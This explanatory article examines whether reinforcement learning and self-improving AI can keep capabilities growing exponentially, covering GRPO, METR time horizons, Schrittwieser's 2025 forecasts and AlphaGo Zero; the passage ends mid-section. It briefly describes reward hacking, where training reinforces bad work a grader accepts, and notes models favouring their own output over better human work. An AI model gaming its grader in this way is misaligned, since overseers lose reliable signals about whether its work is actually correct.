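# Can reinforcement learning and self-improving AI agents sustain exponential AI progress?

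## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and three ways it could feed on itself

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine learning model by scoring its behaviour. The model acts, receives a number (the reward), and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method became famous through systems that play games such as Go. Since late 2024, the leading AI laboratories have applied it on a large scale to language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes RL as an important part of training current models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

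Some researchers expect reinforcement learning (RL), combined with models that train and improve one another, to keep AI capabilities growing exponentially. Others argue that each gain requires far more computation than the last, or that RL works only where software can check the answer. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "self-improvement" and "exponential" each have several meanings.

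### Learning from text and learning from a score

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, and every token yields a correction. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned from a vast amount of text but has not practiced completing tasks.

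RL starts from there. The model produces a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a grader scores it only at the end, often with just 1 for success and 0 for failure. When the grader is an automatic check, such as comparing the output with a known answer or running a suite of software tests, researchers call the score a verifiable reward. The task, the software the model acts in and the grader together make up an environment.

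Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates how much less information RL provides per unit of computation than pre-training. A token carries at most about 16 bits of information for a model that knows nothing, and about 3 bits through most of pre-training, because by then the model can guess much of the text. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and the reasoning models of 2025 wrote 10,000 tokens or more before receiving it. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, which would mean RL provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

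Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn. A grader can award partial credit, and knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay, bases its reply to Ord on that last point. RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and strong gains can appear within ten, which is faster than anything in pre-training. The essay attributes this speed to the fact that the single bit in RL is entirely about the task, while nearly all the bits in pre-training are about something else. This explanation is supported by the finding that training a model token by token on its own successful attempts, as in pre-training, gives worse results than RL, even though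 the data contain far more bits.

The essay is openly speculative, but it does explain why RL can work even though it gives the model little information. It also acknowledges the main limit, which is that a few bits of relevant information can change what a model already does slightly but can't teach it a language from scratch. The base model has to succeed at least occasionally before RL can improve it.

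### One training step, with eight answers

The training software repeatedly collects the model's attempts, scores them, and uses the scores to update the model, which then makes the next attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used method for this update, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Earlier methods needed a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt would score. GRPO drops that network and instead compares the scores of several answers to the same question.

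The software first samples a group of answers, and the grader scores each one. Every answer then gets an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than its companions:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, the software raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Two safeguards help prevent abrupt changes to the model. One limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

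Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Training pushes the model strongly toward each correct answer and weakly away from each wrong one, so on similar problems it becomes a little more likely to reason as it did in the two successes.

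Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a mistake in the middle of a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that corrected it. These errors average out only over many problems. The grader matters just as much, because training reinforces any bad work the grader accepts. This failure is known as reward hacking.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the whole update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update's direction is the average difference between correct and wrong answers. For eight answers, the values are as follows.

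| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows, the eight answers are all wrong or all right, so every reward equals the mean and the update is zero. A problem that the model always solves or never solves therefore leaves the model unchanged, and the computation spent on the eight attempts is wasted.

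Such waste is common. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is all right or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight answers, that is about 10% when p is one in four and 92% when p is one in a hundred. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that the small model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each, and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. Bigger groups help only up to a point, because all 64 attempts had the same result on 11% of the problems. Another option is to keep sampling until the group contains both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts this takes as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is three for a problem the model solves half the time and about a hundred for one it solves 1% of the time.

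The set of useful problems also changes during training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues reported in *DAPO* (2025) that the number of problems with only correct answers kept rising during their run, so fewer problems in each batch still produced an update. They discarded problems whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, and drew new ones until the batch was full. This works as long as there are fresh problems to draw. In a fixed stock, the hardest problems are unusable from the start, and the easier ones stop being useful as the model improves. Continuing RL for long therefore requires a steady supply of problems the model can solve some of the time.

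### Three loops that share a name

AI systems could provide such a supply themselves, and discussions of self-improvement usually begin with this idea. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and complained that terms such as "self-play", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" are used for very different ambitions. There are at least three feedback loops to distinguish: models playing against copies of themselves, models training on data they generate, and AI systems working on AI research.

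Self-play, in the strict sense, means training a system against copies of itself. In a board game, for example, the system plays a copy, the rules determine who won, and training makes the winning moves more likely. Because the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, the system keeps winning about half its games, and a win-or-lose reward carries the most information when wins and losses are evenly split. Nobody has to write new problems, but the task must be a contest whose rules determine the result.

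Many papers on language models also use "self-play" for a looser process, in which a model invents problems and then tries to solve them. According to slides from a talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, this process should not be called self-play because it is not a zero-sum game, has no game-theoretic equilibrium, and resembles a curriculum that the model writes for itself. The distinction matters because the rules of Go determine who won, while a model that sets its own problems can set trivial ones or grade the answers incorrectly.

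That looser practice belongs to the loop in which models make their own training data. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require that this loop run without continuous human supervision and that each round reuse what earlier rounds produced. The model may select its data from existing text, collect it by acting in an environment, or write it. Selection alone can help a good deal. In one project they describe, researchers used a language model's ratings of web pages to build a filter, which cut 1.3 trillion tokens down to the 280 billion most educational. Training on the filtered text gave better results on tests of knowledge than training on the unfiltered text.

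Models can also supply the rewards. For tasks with no simple automatic check, DeepSeek has its V4 model grade attempts against written criteria, and uses RL to improve both its grading and its answers. This loop can be no more reliable than the grader. Chen and colleagues rank possible graders from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with graders higher in the ranking.

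In the remaining loop, AI agents do AI research. They write training code, run experiments and look for better algorithms, and their work goes into building the next model, which may do the same research better. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and writes in *When AI builds itself*, "We are not there yet". Others use the term for any such loop, with or without people in it. Each turn of the loop takes a full development cycle, and part of the gain can be lost, for instance when human review or a shortage of computers for experiments slows the work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models both the delay and the loss mathematically.

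Evidence about one of these loops does not easily carry over to the others. A superhuman Go program shows how well a program can learn by playing copies of itself when the rules score every game without error, but it doesn't show whether a language model can write useful law problems for itself. An AI might also double a research laboratory's output without training on any tokens it generated.

### What "exponential" can mean

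Strictly speaking, a quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval. Something that doubles every year grows by 100% in the first year and by 100% in the tenth. People also use "exponential" for progress whose percentage growth rate rises over time, which is faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the quantity passes any finite level in less than twenty-four months.

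In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how a technology's growth rate changes as the technology improves while outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power, stay fixed. If the rate falls, progress fizzles out; if it stays constant, progress is exponential; and if it rises, the result is what they call self-sustaining acceleration. They describe a constant rate with fixed inputs as a knife-edge, because better AI must help research by exactly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

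In practice, inputs have kept growing, and bigger budgets may fully explain why a measure doubles steadily for years, as the length of the software tasks that models can complete has done. Burtsev argues mathematically that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop, because more computing power can speed up progress without one, and a real loop can start too slowly for anyone to notice. Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, since the automated researchers might run out of easy ideas faster than they improve. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loops are still too weak to produce such acceleration but are getting stronger.

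### Logarithmic returns

Much of the argument about RL turns on one piece of arithmetic. Suppose that scores on some test rise with the logarithm of the computation spent on training:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute then adds the same number of points, b. As an illustration, suppose b is 5, the starting score is 50, and a laboratory multiplies its compute by ten every year. Over four years, compute grows from 1 unit to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, while the score rises from 50 to 55, 60, 65 and 70. The score grows linearly even though compute grows exponentially. The first five points took 9 extra units of compute, and the last five took 9,000.

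If the laboratory only doubles its compute each year, it gains about 1.5 points a year. For the yearly gains themselves to double, from 5 points to 10 to 20, it must multiply compute by ten in the first year, a hundred in the second and ten thousand in the third, which is ten millionfold in total. OpenAI has already made increases of this kind in pre-training, which Ord says it scaled up by a factor of a million, or six tenfold steps, between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Six more steps would take another factor of a million.

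This conclusion depends on how progress is measured, though. A percentage score cannot keep doubling because it is capped at 100, but the length of task a model can complete has no such cap. If each tenfold increase in compute doubled that length, exponential growth in compute would produce exponential growth in task length. The same series of models could gain five points a year on a test while doubling the length of task they can complete each year. So logarithmic returns on a test do not by themselves rule out an exponential trend in another measure. They do mean that the trend lasts only as long as the growth in compute behind it, unless something makes each unit of compute more productive.

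Better algorithms do this. Cunningham and colleagues note that the pre-training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, which is worth nearly three tenfold steps without any more chips. The research loop could matter most here, because AI systems that find such savings faster would offset the logarithmic returns to compute. But the savings may themselves depend on scale, since algorithmic progress has historically relied on ever more compute, and shortages of power and capital could slow its supply.

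## Julian Schrittwieser's 2025 forecast and how it has fared

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser published one of the best-known arguments that AI progress would stay exponential. Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, had earlier worked at Google DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero and MuZero, programs that learned Go and other games through RL. His blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, compares the debate about AI with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many politicians and journalists focused on the small number of cases and ignored how fast it was doubling.

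Schrittwieser describes two forms of this mistake. Some people see a model make errors in its code and conclude that AI will never program as well as a person, even though AI that could program at all was science fiction a few years earlier. Others compare two consecutive models, notice little difference and decide that progress has stopped. The second mistake is easy to make during steady exponential growth. If a capability doubles every seven months, models released two months apart differ by about 22%, which a user could easily miss in conversation. Over three and a half years, the same trend multiplies the capability by 64.

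From what he called a relatively conservative extrapolation, he drew three predictions:

- By mid-2026, models will work autonomously for full days, meaning eight working hours.
- Before the end of 2026, at least one model will match human experts across many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

### Task lengths and blind comparisons

The first prediction extends a trend that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tracked since early 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents tend to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. The length of task an agent can finish is therefore a useful measure of its ability.

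METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts gives the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

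P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. If k is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h and 20% on tasks four times as long.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent takes, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person. At a 50% horizon, the chance of success still varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

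Schrittwieser's other source was GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in the same month. OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to turn real work into 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. A model and a human expert each produce the document, spreadsheet or design the task requires. Another expert from the same occupation compares the two without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons.

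A rate of 50% on that measure would still fall slightly short of parity, because ties count in the model's favour. A model that wins 35 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 50 reaches 50%, even though graders preferred the human's work more often. GDPval also gives the model complete instructions and accepts a single finished product, while professionals often have to work out what a client wants and revise their work several times.

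Schrittwieser's first prediction, a time horizon of eight hours by mid-2026, required about 1.8 doublings from METR's original estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. At the historical rate of one doubling every seven months, a model would reach eight hours in late August 2026. At one doubling every four months, it would get there in March. His date therefore assumed a pace only a little faster than the historical one.

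Extrapolating a trend can't show when it will end. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It could say less about a logistic curve over time, which begins like an exponential and then levels off, because small differences in the early data imply very different ceilings. Epidemics follow this kind of curve, slowing as fewer people are left to infect. The Covid comparison is a good argument against ignoring growth, but not a reason to expect the growth to last for any particular number of years.

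### The part he gives to reinforcement learning

The post relies entirely on measured results, and its argument would be the same if another training method had produced them. In an October 2025 interview with Matt Turck, *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, Schrittwieser described the current training recipe as pre-training followed by RL, with rewards from human preferences, written criteria and automatic checks. He also discussed whether language models might produce ideas as surprising as Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

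Schrittwieser treats RL as one of two main ingredients, which he expected to produce a fast but smooth rise in capability. This is weaker than a claim of recursive self-improvement, and neither METR's trend nor GDPval measures whether AI systems speed up their own development.

### Eight hours by mid-2026

The first prediction probably came true about four months early on METR's benchmark. The table's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The other estimates come from METR (2026), which published them in January when it moved to a larger set of tasks.

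| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

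In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

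The widening intervals in the table reflect a shortage of long tasks. A horizon is easy to estimate when a model succeeds on some tasks and fails on others, but the best models now succeed on nearly everything in the older set. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks are hard enough for the models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had.

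The measured speed of progress also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. It adds that the topics of these tasks were public, so a laboratory could train on similar material without meaning to game the test.

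The trend looks more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. For example, if METR's strongest professionals attempted the hardest tasks, the analysis would underestimate the length of those tasks and the pace of recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

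A larger difficulty is that, according to METR, an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's job. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Its older tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole than when software scored it.

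Figures from OpenAI suggest that coding agents have a much shorter time horizon in the company's own research than METR found. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the agents perform in that research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours or less, under a tenth of the working week that METR found.

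*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor and author Naam (2026), finds a wider gap at 80% success. METR-style horizons inferred from the same models' scores on other benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

The 80% threshold probably exaggerates the gap. Employees sometimes assign tasks that nobody could complete as written, and if more than a fifth of tasks were like this, no model could reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. Impossible tasks explain much less of the tenfold gap at 50%, and that gap is enough to show that METR's horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone inside a company. Comparable figures from Anthropic, Schrittwieser's employer, are scarcer because the company redacted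 most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Expert parity by the end of 2026

The second prediction has less than four weeks left to run, and whether it holds depends on which test is used to judge that a model matches an expert. On GDPval, the benchmark Schrittwieser used, models matched experts a year early. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons with human professionals' work.

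The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a harder test. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent then managed this on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

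The best score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, doubling about every three months. Schrittwieser was right about the speed, and anyone who took the 2.5% as a sign that AI would matter little to freelancers made the mistake he had described. But the best model has not yet reached parity, since it still falls short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a third test of AI models on its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff gave six recent models tasks drawn from their jobs and graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

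The models came closest on a data centre analysis, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a weakness that also matters when models grade their own training data.

Epoch's test is small and covers one organisation. The best model's average of 82% suggests that it did much of each job well, but someone would still have to find and fix the rest. Taking the three tests together, Schrittwieser's second prediction has come true for self-contained assignments with complete instructions, but not for work that requires judgment about what is worth doing.

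His third prediction has another year to run. It is the vaguest of the three, because he did not define "frequently" or "many tasks", and the GDPval results arguably satisfy it already.

### Whether reinforcement learning explains the trend

The predictions that came true do not show that RL was responsible. METR's exponential begins with GPT-2 in 2019, and horizons were doubling about every seven months for years before laboratories applied RL to language models on a large scale. Pre-training budgets grew enormously over that time. RL can therefore account for at most the acceleration since 2024, a period in which METR found horizons doubling every 89 days.

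*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates the growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and links the change to the scaling of RL. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The reasoning is that RL compute could grow quickly because it started from a very small base. A laboratory that spends 1% of its training compute on RL can increase that part fiftyfold while raising its total by only about half. Once RL accounts for a large share, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the total budget.

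The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. The doubling time was 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold growth a year. Either RL still had room to catch up, or something else was also driving the trend. Over the same period, the software for running agents improved, base models grew larger and inference compute increased, and METR's chart does not show how much each contributed.

Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also gives evidence against a simple causal story. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in RL could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Laboratories did scale up RL considerably, but the horizon made no very large jumps. It doubled somewhat faster, about every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024, and RL may well have contributed to that faster pace.

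Comparing different kinds of task is a better test, because RL should help most where software can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark on which models work without external tools. Recent RL training has not focused on that setup, so one would expect this pattern if RL caused the acceleration. However, Epoch cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

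The same pattern suggests that well-specified tasks make models look more capable than they are. Laboratories can use a benchmark that software can score as a template for an RL environment, and so train on tasks that closely resemble the ones evaluators use. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem by adding tasks that require judgment. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

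Models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated the best evaluation designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". METR has also found exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete in several domains outside software, though the lengths themselves differ widely between domains. Models are therefore improving on more than the tasks in METR's main chart, but METR has too few judgment tasks to tell how fast they are improving at those.

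## AlphaGo Zero: improvement by self-play in board games

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The board allows about 10^170 positions, far too many for any computer to search.

In the second game, AlphaGo's Move 37 was so unusual that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was where AlphaGo needed it to win. Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. It concluded that in other fields, similar programs could find solutions that people had learned to avoid or would never consider. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026)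 still described the move as proof that AI could go beyond imitating experts. He added that true invention would require more, such as creating a game as deep as Go.

AlphaGo's Move 37 is weaker evidence for self-play than its fame suggests, because people find such moves too. Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and it won him the game. AlphaGo was also trained on human games before it played against itself, so the match could not show how well a program would play if it learned from self-play alone.

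### The training loop

In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and trained without any human games. Its training repeats five steps.

1. **The network proposes moves.** A neural network takes in the board and outputs a probability for every move and a value, which estimates who will win.
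2. **Tree search improves on the proposal.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the average value of every move along the way.
3. **The program plays both sides.** It chooses moves according to how many simulations each one received. When the game ends, software scores it as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
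4. **The network learns from the game.** Training moves the network's probabilities toward the search's choices, and its value toward the actual result.
5. **The new network takes over.** After every 1,000 training updates, the latest network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it plays the next self-play games.

In step 2, each simulation picks the move with the highest score at every position it passes through:

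score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number of all simulations through the position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as n grows, so the search starts with the moves the network rated most probable and gradually shifts to those with the highest average values.

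Step 4 minimises a single number for each position:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the game's result and v is the network's estimate of it, while π is the search's share of simulations for each move and p is the network's probability for it. (The full formula adds a small penalty for large network weights.)

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 10%. The search finds that B leads to better positions, so it spends 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations on B and 400 on A. These shares, 62.5% for B and 25% for A, become the training targets. After training, the network gives B a higher probability in similar positions. The next search starts from these improved probabilities and can use its 1,600 simulations to look for even better moves.

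The search only helps if the network's estimates of who will win are roughly right, and at the start they are random. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, Jang, a former Google DeepMind researcher who rebuilt a Go program in 2026, explains that training gets past this because the network at first mainly learns from finished games who wins from a given position. Positions near the end are easy to judge, and the search carries those judgments back to earlier positions.

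Jang also describes how the loop can break if the program always resigns lost games early. The network may lose its ability to evaluate late positions, and the search then produces worse moves than the network alone would. One remedy is to play some games to the end. Silver and colleagues did this in 10% of games, to check that AlphaGo Zero rarely resigned games it could have won.

### Results after three days and after forty

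The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

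The table gives the programs' Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | Self-play only | 5,185 |
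| The same network without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score was due to a better network design as well as self-play. In a separate comparison, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and that combining move prediction and evaluation in one network added about 600 more. Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same design and learning algorithm as Zero, but started from human games and had some handcrafted Go knowledge. Zero's win over Master shows that a program can reach the highest level without human games.

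In a cleaner test of how the data source affects play, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and then favored previously unknown variations. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners study early, only much later in training.

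Without search, the final network's rating falls by more than 2,100 points, to slightly below AlphaGo Fan's, as the last row of the table shows. The network had learned much of what search would find, but superhuman play still required inference compute for search at every move.

AlphaGo Zero is an example of self-play but not of AI doing AI research, because the loop improved the network's play without changing the learning algorithm. People later made the training much more efficient. According to Jang, the open-source program KataGo cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40. Jang's own final training run cost about $3,000, though the model had the advantage of practising against KataGo.

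### From Go to chess, shogi and Atari

AlphaZero, which followed within months, applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that it was slightly stronger at Go than AlphaGo Zero even though it did not use the board's symmetry. In chess it beat Stockfish, one of the best specialised programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing and judging positions better.

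MuZero did not need to be given the rules for its search. It learned its own model of how a game unfolds, searched within that model, and mastered Atari video games as well as the three board games. This extended the method to problems whose workings nobody has written down. However, MuZero still learned from real games with reliable scores, so it did not extend the method to problems where nobody can tell whether an attempt succeeded.

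### Why the loop worked

Go suits this kind of training unusually well, partly because its exact rules let software play out any sequence of moves and score any finished game without error. Silver and colleagues still had to choose the scoring system carefully. Human players usually stop once they agree which stones are lost, and their scoring methods don't give a clear result if a game ends before the borders are settled. AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a program score any final position by counting.

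Simulated games are also quick to produce. The three-day run produced about 19 finished games a second, with roughly 0.4 seconds of search per move. An AI agent can take minutes or hours to attempt one realistic programming task, so collecting millions of attempts takes far more computing time. AlphaGo Zero also never ran out of useful practice, because it played against copies of itself and so always had a well-matched opponent.

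AlphaGo Zero differs most from language models in how much it learns from each attempt. In the RL method DeepSeek introduced for language models, every token in an answer receives the same credit or blame. AlphaGo Zero gets a separate target for every move, including the moves in games it lost. Over the 40-day run, training sampled about 6.3 billion positions, some probably more than once, from 29 million games. Each position came with the probability that the search gave to every available move.

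Jang illustrates the advantage of tree search with two equally strong players who play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games, thanks to a single better move in one of them. If training reinforces everything the winners did, that move is only one of about 30,000 played. Tree search avoids this problem by suggesting a better move at each position, so there is no need to work out which moves caused a win. Jang acknowledges that reinforcing whole games can still work with enough of them, and language-model RL shows that it does.

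Researchers have tried to apply tree search to language models, but the method fits them poorly. The scoring formula above relies on trying the same move repeatedly, but a model reasoning in words has so many possible next steps that it would almost never repeat one. It is also hard to judge a half-finished argument the way a network judges a half-finished game. Jang thinks some form of search may yet return. Formal mathematics is already a partial exception, since Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's search.

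### How strength grew with compute in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much compute each further improvement takes, which the AlphaGo Zero results do not show. The study used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board, because the rules are simple and the board can be any size.

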